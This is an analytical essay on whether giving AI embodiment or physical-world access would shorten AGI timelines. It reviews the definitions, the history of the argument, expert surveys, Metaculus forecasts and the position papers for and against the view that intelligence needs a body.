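# Would access to the physical world bring general AI sooner? Embodiment, grounding and AI timelines

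## What it would mean for real-world access to bring general intelligence sooner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The largest American and European AI companies pursue it mainly through language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers often train these models further with images, human feedback or practice on tasks. Some researchers and companies think this approach is slow or won't lead to AGI. They argue that an AI that could see, touch and move things in the physical world would learn what text leaves out and reach general intelligence sooner.

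*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sets out the theoretical case for embodied AI as its supporters make it. Robots learn under real constraints, so they should invent fewer falsehoods. They could pick up social and emotional skills from the people around them. The physical world is the only limit on their data, and as they get better at handling objects, they collect more data, which improves their skill further. Networked machines, each sampling a different part of the world, could also share what they learn as they learn it, "thereby shortening the path to AGI". Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University, whom the study quotes, call the lack of physical interaction in large models a bottleneck on that path.

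American versions are looser. Elon Musk posted on 4 March 2026 that Tesla would be "probably the first" company to make AGI in humanoid form (Ekpotu, 2026, *Elon Musk*, eWeek). PYMNTS's *Physical AI May Be the Path to AGI, Experts Say* explained the thesis behind the post, that machines acting in the physical world may lead to AGI more directly than software in a data center.

None of these statements includes an estimate of how many years would be saved. Musk does give dates for AGI, but the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026) noted that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. Hannas and colleagues write that it is hard to tell how much of China's research on embodied AI will speed up AGI and how much will only produce better robots.

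### The terms

Embodiment means perceiving and acting in the physical world through a body with sensors and actuators (motors, grippers and other moving parts). A robot vacuum cleaner does this when it bumps into a chair leg and turns away. Virtual embodiment means controlling a simulated body in a simulated world, as when a program steers a video-game character around a wall.

Papers use the word "embodiment" differently. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reserve it for spatial presence in the physical world. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) also includes on-screen avatars but excludes web agents that have no visual form. The title of *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) extends the word to programs that operate a computer through its screen. If clicking on a web page counts as embodiment, we can infer very little about robots from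 the claim that embodiment speeds up AI.

Grounding is a link between a system's symbols or internal states and the things outside it that they stand for. A child who has touched a stove links the word "hot" to a sensation, and not only to the other words in its definition. A body is one way to get grounding. Real-world access is broader than embodiment and covers any channel through which a system learns from the physical world, including recorded video, robots and laboratory instruments. For example, a model without a body has real-world access if it is trained on doorbell-camera footage.

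An AGI would be like a new colleague who can do the accounts this week and learn to draft contracts the next. Definitions differ on whether it must also be able to do physical work, such as fixing the office tap. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the name "physical AGI" for a system that combines broad understanding and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and that solves unfamiliar problems there about as well as a capable person. Hannas and colleagues quote Wang Yequan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Sun Aixin of Nanyang Technological University, who describe embodied AI as either an essential pathway to AGI or a part of its definition. These are very different claims. If physical skill is part of the definition, then AGI needs a body by definition, but that doesn't show what a machine must experience in order to reason well.

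### Requirement, accelerator or by-product

If general intelligence requires physical experience, AGI will arrive when machines have had the necessary experience or when everything else is ready, whichever comes later. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes this requirement as a hypothesis because the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, though it adds that a body may not be sufficient. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts converging evidence that human concepts grow out of sensing and moving, but finds that the evidence does not establish that a disembodied system cannot reach general intelligence.

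If physical experience is instead an accelerator, it helps, but simulation, video, or more text and computing power could take its place, and AGI arrives by whichever route gets there first. Ma and Narayanan hold a view of this kind. They deny that intelligence needs a body, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment because a simulated environment of comparable complexity and consistency is so hard to build. They also concede that, although a system could learn about gravity from images alone, it would probably need much less computation with a body. This saving matters less for AGI than it may seem, since they regard physical intuition as optional for intelligence.

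In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador, Escola and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, suggest that building systems with the perceptual and motor abilities of animals could be most of the work towards general AI, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be considerably smaller (quoted in Hannas and colleagues). If so, the physical route might finish quickly once it is well under way. But the passage gives no date for matching an animal, and if that takes thirty years, a short last step will save little time.

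The remaining possibility is that capable robots are a by-product of general intelligence. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* describes a path in this direction, from software to robots. Agents that operate computers first learned to locate buttons and other elements on a screen. They then practised in software environments through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes actions more likely when they earn more reward. After that, developers worked on speed and real-time interaction. Robots could go through the same stages in simulators, which code-writing models are making more realistic. The paper does not argue that AGI has to come before good robots. If AGI does have to come first, though, extra physical experience would not change the date of AGI defined without physical tasks. AGI defined to include those tasks would arrive later, after however long the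 robots take to develop.

### How large the shortening can be

The natural measure of the claim is a subtraction:

shortening = expected date of AGI without added real-world access − expected date with it

The word "added" is there because language models already have some contact with the world through photographs and people's writing about it. The comparison is between developers continuing as they are and developers also supplying video, robots or instruments on a larger scale.

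If a forecaster already expects AGI in four years, real-world access can bring it forward by four years at most. Access could therefore shorten a forecast from "decades to years" only if the forecaster expects AGI to take decades, and most people who expect that also expect language models to stall. Hannas and colleagues name LeCun, Gary Marcus and Richard Sutton among the Western researchers who doubt that improving these models will produce human-level intelligence, and Huang Tiejun and Song-Chun Zhu among the Chinese ones.

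Two forecasters can thus agree on everything about robots and still disagree about the shortening. Say both believe that a program built around physical experience would reach AGI in ten years. The one who expects language models to need thirty years sees a shortening of twenty. The other, who expects them to need four, sees none, because the robots would arrive at a problem already solved. (This assumes that the robot program does not draw money and researchers away from language models. If it did, it could even cause a delay.)

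When forecasts are uncertain, physical access can shorten the expected wait for AGI without changing the median date. A hypothetical forecaster might give language models a 70% chance of reaching AGI in four years and a 30% chance of stalling and taking forty. The expected wait is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 40, or 14.8 years. A physical route that would certainly take fifteen years makes no difference if language models succeed in four, but it cuts the wait from forty years to fifteen if they stall. The expected wait falls by 7.5 years, to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 15, or 7.3 years. The median date, with even odds of AGI before or after it, is still four years away, so a survey that collected medians would show no change. If a stall meant that language models never reached AGI, the expected wait without the physical route would be infinite, and only the median or the probability of AGI by a fixed year would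 be useful.

If AGI requires physical experience, the effect on timelines depends on the comparison. Providing that experience brings AGI sooner, because AGI would never arrive without it. But coming to believe in the requirement can push a forecast later. Someone who expected language models to reach AGI by 2030, then became convinced that a body is necessary, would move their forecast five years later if they expected machines to lack the right experience until 2035.

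People who build robots give some reason to take the longer wait seriously. Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026) reports that speakers at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 put embodied AI at least five years behind language models and partly blamed scarce physical-world data. The following month, Gao Yang, co-founder of the Chinese robotics company Spirit AI, said robot "brains" could have a breakthrough comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by about mid-2027. But Reuters' *Founder of Chinese startup Spirit AI says robot brains set for 2027* also reports the company's view that robots could need at least eight years to enter homes, again because of a lack of data. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), quotes the researcher Vincent Sitzmann on the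 goal of loading a trained AI onto a robot it has never encountered and having it work out both its surroundings and its own body, which he thinks is decades away.

These dates are not forecasts of AGI, because a household robot has to be safe and dexterous in unfamiliar homes, while a system that only needs some physical experience to reason well might get enough of it in a laboratory. Still, anyone who argues that AGI requires a body should estimate when robot bodies will be good enough, and for now such estimates tend to be later than the shorter forecasts for language models.

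### Where the argument comes from

Researchers have looked for shortcuts to machine intelligence since the field began, and the first to propose one also estimated how long the work would take without it. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in typed conversation, and guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write it all. He found that too slow, and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

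The saving in this scheme came from learning and had little to do with a body. The machine would have no legs and possibly no eyes. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. (Keller learned words through touch, so her case is better evidence that eyes and ears are unnecessary than that a body is.) At the end of the paper, he suggested that researchers could begin with an abstract activity such as chess, or give a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it English like a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought they should try both.

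Forty years later, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) gave a reason for preferring the sense organs in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He was criticizing the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. He asked readers to imagine having to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry would lead to more characters, and the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Codebreakers can sometimes do something similar, but only by drawing on a language they already know and their experience in the world.

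Harnad's solution was to build meaning up from the senses. A system would keep analog copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, which is enough to judge whether two horses look alike. To recognise something as a horse, it would also need a filter, usually a learned one, that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" names whatever passes the filter. Other words can then be learned from descriptions. For example, a learner who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. So even on this account, only some words have to be learned through direct contact with the world.

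The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, went further and dropped the central store of symbols. His mobile robots ran separate activities in parallel, each connected directly to the world through its own perception and action, and moved around ordinary offices without supervision. A reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, objected that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed that agents work inside operating systems and databases instead. Experiments there take less money, effort and expertise, which suggests that AI research could move faster without robots.

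Harnad and Brooks both argued against programs whose symbols and rules people had written by hand. Language models learn their internal representations from text. Researchers have found representations of space and time among them, as Ma and Narayanan recount, so scholars now disagree over whether text alone can connect words to the world.

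## Forecasts that ask about bodies: expert surveys and two Metaculus questions

To estimate how much time physical access would save, we need a date for AGI without it. Forecasters have published many dates for AGI, and a few of them also considered embodiment. Some surveys asked AI researchers whether robotics was a promising route to AGI. One well-known forecasting question includes a physical task in its definition of AGI, so we can compare its date with the date from a similar question that has no physical task.

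### What AI researchers thought of robotics

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, an AGI conference in Washington in March 2009, and reported the results in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). Eleven of the 21 were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked at companies or independent research organizations, and one was a patent attorney. The researchers asked them when AI would reach four milestones, which technical approaches would get it there, and whether the first AGIs would have a physical body, a virtual one or only a minimal one.

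A few respondents were very optimistic about robotics as the right path to AGI in the relatively near term. The rest thought robotics was probably unnecessary. So the idea that robots would bring AGI sooner is older than modern language models, and it was a minority view even among people trying to build AGI.

One of the four milestones was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts warns that people who attend a conference on AGI are probably more optimistic than other experts. It's also unclear which version of the test respondents had in mind. The researchers told those who asked to think of a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one.

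In a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when they expected "high-level machine intelligence". They contacted 549 people from conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, a Greek AI association and a list of 100 leading researchers. The 170 who replied gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of such intelligence. The median was also 2040 among people from the AGI conferences, and between 2048 and 2050 in the other three groups.

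Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches were likely to contribute most. On the results page of PT-AI, the philosophy of AI conference, embodied systems came seventh with 34.9%, well behind cognitive science at 47.9%. Robotics got 4.1%, or about seven people. Respondents could choose several approaches, and the percentages add up to about 474%, so they chose between four and five on average. Someone who chose "embodied systems" may have thought bodies would help without thinking AGI depended on them.

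Eight times as many people chose embodied systems as chose robotics, which seems odd because a robot is the obvious example of an embodied system. Some respondents may have had simulated bodies in mind. Others may have thought that "embodied systems" already covered robots, or that robotics as a discipline was too concerned with motors and factory arms to help. The results break down the dates by group, not by preferred approach, so they don't show whether the people who favored embodiment expected AGI any sooner.

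These votes were a poor guide to what would work. Artificial neural networks (39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%) scored only slightly higher than embodied systems, and today's language models rely on all three. At AGI-09, a strong majority wanted to integrate several approaches. Probability theory was the most popular specific technique, but few people strongly supported it. The low vote is therefore weak evidence against robotics.

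In a more recent survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), some 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches, the main alternative to the physical route, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is part of AAAI (2025), a report with separate chapters on embodied AI and AGI. According to Robohub's *Report on the future of AI research*, a panel of 24 researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and collected the opinions of 475 others. Of those 475, 67% were academics and 19% worked at companies, according to van der Weij in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

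Someone who doubts that scaling will be enough might think that what is missing is better memory, explicit logical reasoning or a new learning algorithm, rather than robots.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked more directly about embodiment as a weakness of AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys several hundred AI scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025. The experts predicted what percentage of the panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that embodiment was a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. Their median answer was 50%. The median was also 50% for generalization, compared with 55% for metacognition (knowing what one doesn't know) and 20% for memory.

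The experts were guessing how their colleagues would vote, so the median of 50% isn't their estimate of the chance that AI would lack a body in 2030. They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 30% to 75%.

Experts who gave low numbers pointed to Waymo's driverless cars as evidence that machines can handle physical space, or expected more data and computing power to solve the problem. Those who gave high numbers replied that robots have to work in real places to produce training data, which is hard to do on a large scale. One roboticist wrote that embodied AI is "severely data restricted". This argument is about how soon robots will be good. An expert who accepts it could still expect a system without a body to reach AGI by 2030, or could think that AGI won't arrive until robots are good.

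### Two definitions of general AI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events, and it combines the forecasts into a community prediction. Two of its questions are about when developers will announce a general AI system, but only one requires the system to be skilled with a robot.

The easier question now concerns a "weakly general" AI system. When it opened in January 2020, the title simply said "Artificial General Intelligence". In Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single system has to do four things:

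- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges mistake for a person
- score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to (in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", what is too big?)
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
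- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be unified. For example, it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. This requirement stops a developer from bundling a chess engine, a chatbot and a game player and calling the result general.

The harder question drops the word "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its wording. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text, and judges try to expose the machine with difficult questions. It must also score highly on a broad set of exam questions and on interview-level programming problems. Finally, given suitable actuators and written instructions, it must be able to assemble a scale model of a car.

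Both questions involve at least some form of body. The easier one includes *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player steers a character past skulls and over pits, a simple kind of virtual embodiment. The harder one has no video game and involves a physical body instead.

The gap between the two Metaculus questions' median dates has narrowed a great deal. Hadshar, in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives both medians for 31 October 2022. The page for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), showed both medians at the end of October 2025.

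| When people made the forecasts | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 12 years | Hadshar |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | about 5.7 years | Anthony |
| About spring 2026 | 11 April 2028 | September 2032 | about 4.4 years | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | about 3.2 years | Metaculus |

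The gap has narrowed since October 2025 almost entirely because the median for the harder question moved about two years and seven months earlier. The median for weakly general AI moved by only six weeks.

### Why the gap is not the price of a robot

Those 3.2 years are not necessarily the extra time that forecasters allow for physical skill, because the other clauses differ too. Two hours of hostile questioning, with pictures and recordings, is a much harder test than the conversation in the easier question. If a system could build the car in 2028 but couldn't pass the questioning until 2030, the robot clause would not delay the forecast date.

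A system qualifies only when it satisfies its last remaining clause, so the date of general AI is the latest of four dates:

date of general AI = latest of (conversation, exam questions, programming, robot assembly)

To measure how much delay the robot clause adds, we would have to ask the same people when AI will have satisfied the first three clauses and when it will have satisfied all four, then subtract the first date from the second. The delay depends on how the clauses are related as well as on how hard they are. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of satisfying each of two clauses by 2030. If they are independent, it has only a 25% chance of satisfying both by then, so the median date for the pair is after 2030 even though neither clause is harder than the other. Each clause would need about a 71% chance for the pair to reach 50%. But if a single advance would satisfy both clauses, the second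 adds no delay.

Questions about physical skills alone give a rough check. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus (2024) was March 2027 for a machine that could match a kindergartner at building with LEGO, and August 2032 for a reliable, general household robot. Assembling a model car probably falls between the two. The median for general AI that month was June 2033, later than both. This suggests that forecasters saw other obstacles besides the robot clause, and perhaps bigger ones. The evidence is thin, because only 53 people had answered the household robot question and 219 the LEGO one.

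The easier question disqualifies a model that has seen more than ten SAT exams in training, however good it is at mathematics, and a model trained on a large part of the internet very likely has. Some forecasters may give a late date because of this technicality. If they do, the gap between the two questions' forecasts is smaller than the difference in difficulty would justify.

The medians also move too much for a three-year gap to mean much. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 in February 2025. By late October it was June 2033, and it has since moved back to November 2030. The middle half of the latest forecasts for general AI spans more than eight years, from March 2028 to October 2036.

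Some of the recent movement probably reflects optimism about robots. Another Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, asks whether a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. The probability rose from 45% with 72 forecasters to 74% with 112. Cheap robots that learn by watching would make the model car task easier, but they wouldn't help with the two-hour conversation.

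Even an exact estimate of the delay added by the robot clause would measure only how much later AGI arrives if its definition includes physical tasks. It would not measure whether physical experience makes the rest of general intelligence arrive sooner, as supporters of embodied AI claim. If they are right that AGI requires a body, any system that passed the two-hour test would already have learned from physical experience, and the robot clause might add almost no delay. Someone who thinks that AGI will quickly design good robots would also expect a small delay. So the narrowing gap is compatible with opposite views about what bodies contribute.

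### How much the sample and the wording matter

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. One question was about a unified AI system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours. This is close to Metaculus' harder definition, but with the video game in place of the model car.

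On 31 October 2022, the tournament's experts had a median of 2046 and its superforecasters 2060, according to Hadshar, both later than the Metaculus median of 2040. If the robot requirement were the main reason for late dates, the tournament's dates should have been earlier than Metaculus', so the choice of forecasters evidently made more difference. Only about two dozen experts and three dozen superforecasters answered this question, and they stopped updating a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their dates are now mainly of historical interest.

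The same tournament shows what wording can do. In a survey after it ended, superforecasters gave a median probability of only 13% to AGI by 2070. Yet their median date for the four-part system was 2060. The later survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree. That is a much higher bar than four tests, and much of human labor is physical. (More superforecasters answered the later survey, and the organizers gave them no incentive for accuracy, so not all of the difference comes from the definition.)

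Wording had an even larger effect in a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in fall 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as the most recent large survey of its kind as of early 2026. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labor was 2116. The 2047 date was thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the previous year.

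A 69-year gap between the forecasts for automating every task and every job is hard to defend, since a job consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the time businesses need to adopt AI. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible and ignore adoption. It seems more likely that the word "occupation" made people picture everything a nurse or plumber does, including the lifting and improvising, while "task" made them picture something small. If so, physical work may account for part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from the survey. Both forecasts were also made before three years of fast progress.

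The definition of AGI in the newest LEAP results explicitly excludes physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on forecasts from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

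Even so, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates also assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and gave 2050 as the midpoint if that happened. Without the assumption, the date for even odds is later. We need the year in which 80% multiplied by the conditional probability reaches 50%, which means a conditional probability of 62.5%. The experts gave 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so that year would be around 2057. (This is only approximate, because it combines medians from different answers.)

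The LEAP definition, which has no physical tasks, thus has a forecast date about twenty years later than the Metaculus definition that includes a robot. The LEAP definition is demanding in other ways, since it covers every office profession and requires most of a panel of experts to agree that AGI has arrived. The forecasters are different too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

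Other groups expect AGI much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of a sample made up largely of junior AI professionals expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skill in 2025 were mostly accurate. FutureSearch tracks individual researchers who have published dates more than once. Its definition requires only that AI do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, so it also leaves out robots.

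Recent experience favors the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, for example, experts forecast results on a benchmark from METR, a research organization that measures how long a software task AI can complete, judged by the time a human expert would take. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

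Someone who underestimated progress on every software benchmark over a year or so could still be right to forecast AGI in 2050, because some harder problem could take decades. But such underestimates are a reason to give somewhat less weight to the later dates.

The most time that physical access could save also depends on which forecast is used. At the end of 2026, Metaculus' median for general AI is a little under four years away, while the LEAP experts' median is more than twenty years away. The choice between them can make the claim about embodiment sound modest or enormous.

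### The question that nobody asked

None of these surveys or forecasting questions asked how far the date of AGI would move if developers gave AI more access to the physical world. The AGI-09 survey asked the most similar question, but about money. Participants gave dates for each milestone as things stood, and then again assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year. (Because of a typing error, some were asked about $1 billion.) The dates changed by only a few years. Several respondents thought that so much money would slow the field, because researchers would spend their time on funding and administration.

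The same method would work for robots, video or laboratory instruments. It would also avoid a problem with treating existing forecasts as dates for AGI without physical access. Someone who predicts AGI in 2030 has already taken into account the robots and video models they expect companies to build by then. If they believe these will help, their forecast already includes part of the benefit, and subtracting more years for physical access would count some of that benefit twice.

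Careless wording could still make the result misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some event occurs, from causal ones, which estimate what difference the event makes. Suppose we ask forecasters when AGI will arrive if a company has a million robots collecting data by 2029. A sensible forecaster might give an early date without believing that robot data helps, because a world with a million useful robots is probably one in which AI has advanced quickly and investors have plenty of money.

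A better question would give developers robots for a reason unrelated to progress in AI. For example, it could ask forecasters to imagine a world where a philanthropist gives every major developer free access to a million robots in 2028, and the same world without the gift. For each world, forecasters would give a date for AGI and the probability of AGI by several fixed years, so that their answers would show a benefit even if robots helped only in scenarios where language models stall. The definition of AGI would have to exclude physical tasks, because otherwise the robots could bring the date forward just by learning to build the model car.

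## The published arguments over whether a body is needed

Nobody has asked forecasters how much time physical access would save, so the argument that it would save time rests in large part on position papers. Several of these papers conclude that AGI needs embodiment, but they start from different premises. Those premises determine what a developer would have to build and whether ordinary robots would help.

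### Arguments that turn on the definition

In June 2025 Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, argued in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* that joining models of text, images and actions together would not produce AGI in the near term. He starts from a definition: an AGI must be able to solve problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car or untying a knot. The argument then takes three lines:

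1. An AGI can solve problems in every domain.
2. Some of those problems are physical.
3. Therefore, a system that can't solve physical problems isn't an AGI.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but no definition that includes physical skill shows how an AGI has to learn. A system might learn to reason entirely from text and then spend six months learning to control a robot. Extra robots could shorten those six months, but they would not help it learn to reason any sooner.

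Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that an AGI must be able to control a robot, because they think what people most often want from AGI is a robot that can do whatever a person can. They anticipate the objection that walking and grasping belong to robotics, while AGI is about planning and reasoning. They reply that the same logic would let researchers exclude vision and language too, and that the history of AI shows that abstract planning leaves out the hard parts. For example, a planner can't find a workable route through a building if it ignores headroom and how much weight the floor can hold. That is true, but an engineer can get both facts from drawings, so the example shows that a planner needs information about the building, not that it needs a body.

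Tan and Jaiswal also argue that, because there is no accepted test for AGI, its arrival will depend on a consensus among leading researchers. No such consensus formed when computers beat people at chess or when language models passed law exams. They predict that most discerning researchers won't agree that AGI has arrived until a system has controlled a robot for a long time in live, uncontrolled conditions. They may be right about researchers, but this argument is about when AGI will be recognized, not when it will arrive. It would matter for a forecasting question that an expert panel resolves, unless the question excludes physical work, as the newest LEAP definition does.

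Some definitions concern how a system works internally. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, separate human-level intelligence, which matches what people achieve, from human-like intelligence, which works by comparable processes. A machine could have either without the other. Their own definition, which they acknowledge is a stipulation, is of the human-like kind and requires "embodied sensory fusion", among other things. Embodiment could be essential to AI of that kind without affecting when AI can do a lawyer's or a programmer's job.

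*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. In the enactive tradition, which treats perception as something an organism does, a system is autonomous only if it has a body that sustains and regulates itself. The paper criticizes ordinary robotics for using the body only to carry out decisions computed elsewhere. By this standard, a humanoid robot in a warehouse is hardly closer to autonomy than a chatbot. If AGI required this kind of autonomy, building more such robots would not bring it closer, and developers would have to build something more like an artificial organism.

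### Every agreed example has a body

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of an August 2025 workshop, argues for a body on the grounds that every known example of intelligence has one. It adds that human behavior is continuous with the complex behavior of chimpanzees, dolphins and octopuses, so there is no obvious point in evolution where intelligence became separate from the body.

These creatures also share many other traits. They all consist of living cells, take in oxygen and descend from other organisms, yet nobody concludes that an AGI needs oxygen. To single out the body, we need to explain what it contributes, and once we have that explanation, the examples add little. Ma and Narayanan make a similar objection. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, they treat humanity as a sample of one and ask of each human trait whether any general intelligence would need it or people merely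 happen to have it.

The word "agreed" also affects the result. The obvious candidate for a general intelligence without a body is a language model, and one reason people dispute its intelligence is that it has no body. If that is grounds for leaving it off the list, the list can only ever contain creatures with bodies. *NeuroAI and Beyond* concedes that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggests that embodiment may turn this into the "actual" kind. For a forecast of what AI can do, it is hard to see what would hang on the difference. (The report also counts simulated bodies as embodiment, so even its own hypothesis doesn't strictly call for robots.)

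Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, make the same appeal to known intelligences but also cite an experiment. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. In each pair, one kitten turned the carousel by walking, while the other rode along and saw the same things. Only the kittens that walked developed normal vision.

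This is evidence that acting matters as well as seeing. But the passenger had a body too, with working eyes and legs. It lacked control over what it saw next, which a program can have without legs. The damage was also to vision, which is much narrower than general intelligence.

Paolo and colleagues would probably not object to the first point, because they count anything that perceives its environment, acts on it and learns from the results as having a body. Their example is a router that adapts to the traffic on a telecommunications network, and they expect that future personal assistants built on language models could qualify "within a symbolic realm". Under this broad definition, AGI may well need a body, but that gives no reason to expect anything from humanoid robots, because a developer could meet the requirement with software agents that keep learning from their users.

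### What words leave out

Other arguments start from the limits of text. Tan and Jaiswal point out that a sentence is one interpretation of a scene. "A room with toys on the floor" suggests a mess but leaves out details that determine how messy the room is. The answer to "Can I eat this banana?" depends on who owns it, whether the person asking has an allergy and whether the banana is made of wax. They argue that even an explanation of ripeness ultimately relies on other people having eaten bananas of that shade without harm.

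Spiegel responds to a well-known result about the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model only on sequences of legal moves and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal states, which suggested that it had built a model of the board. Spiegel argues that a list of Othello moves fixes the whole position, whereas no description fixes the state of a kitchen. People can play Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. He also cites an analysis that found shortcuts in the Othello model, such as treating one square as empty if it had not been played before a particular other square, which isn't true in every game. He guesses that language models have memorized extremely elaborate rules of syntax. Such a model could reject "The fridge is in the apple" because its rules allow apples in fridges and not the reverse, without representing the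 size of either.

The argument has three premises: text omits some facts about the physical world, a system trained only on text can't learn those facts, and general intelligence needs them. If all three are true, text is not enough, but there are several ways to supply the missing facts. A camera on a shelf, for example, records exactly how the toys lie on the floor without touching them.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) disputes the third premise in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses, and finds no good reason why it couldn't work out that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He thinks theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or action are plausible for some thoughts, but much less plausible for all of them. A pure thinker still could not fully grasp red or pain, it would not know how to ride a bicycle,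 and its idea of space might be purely mathematical.

Language removes some of these limits. Chalmers argues that a system that reads about Barack Obama can think about him, because the name reached it through a chain of speakers that began with Obama himself. Similarly, somebody had to eat a banana, but everyone else can learn about bananas from them. Most people who know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous have never tried one. Chalmers rejects the argument that language models can't think because they lack senses, but he does not claim that they do think.

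The effect on timelines depends on what language models are missing. If it is mostly visible, video could supply it quickly. If it mostly involves force and touch, somebody has to collect it with robots or instruments, and Spiegel himself says that embodied data on the necessary scale doesn't exist. His argument is therefore a better reason to expect general AI later from language models than to expect it soon from embodied systems.

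### Watching and intervening

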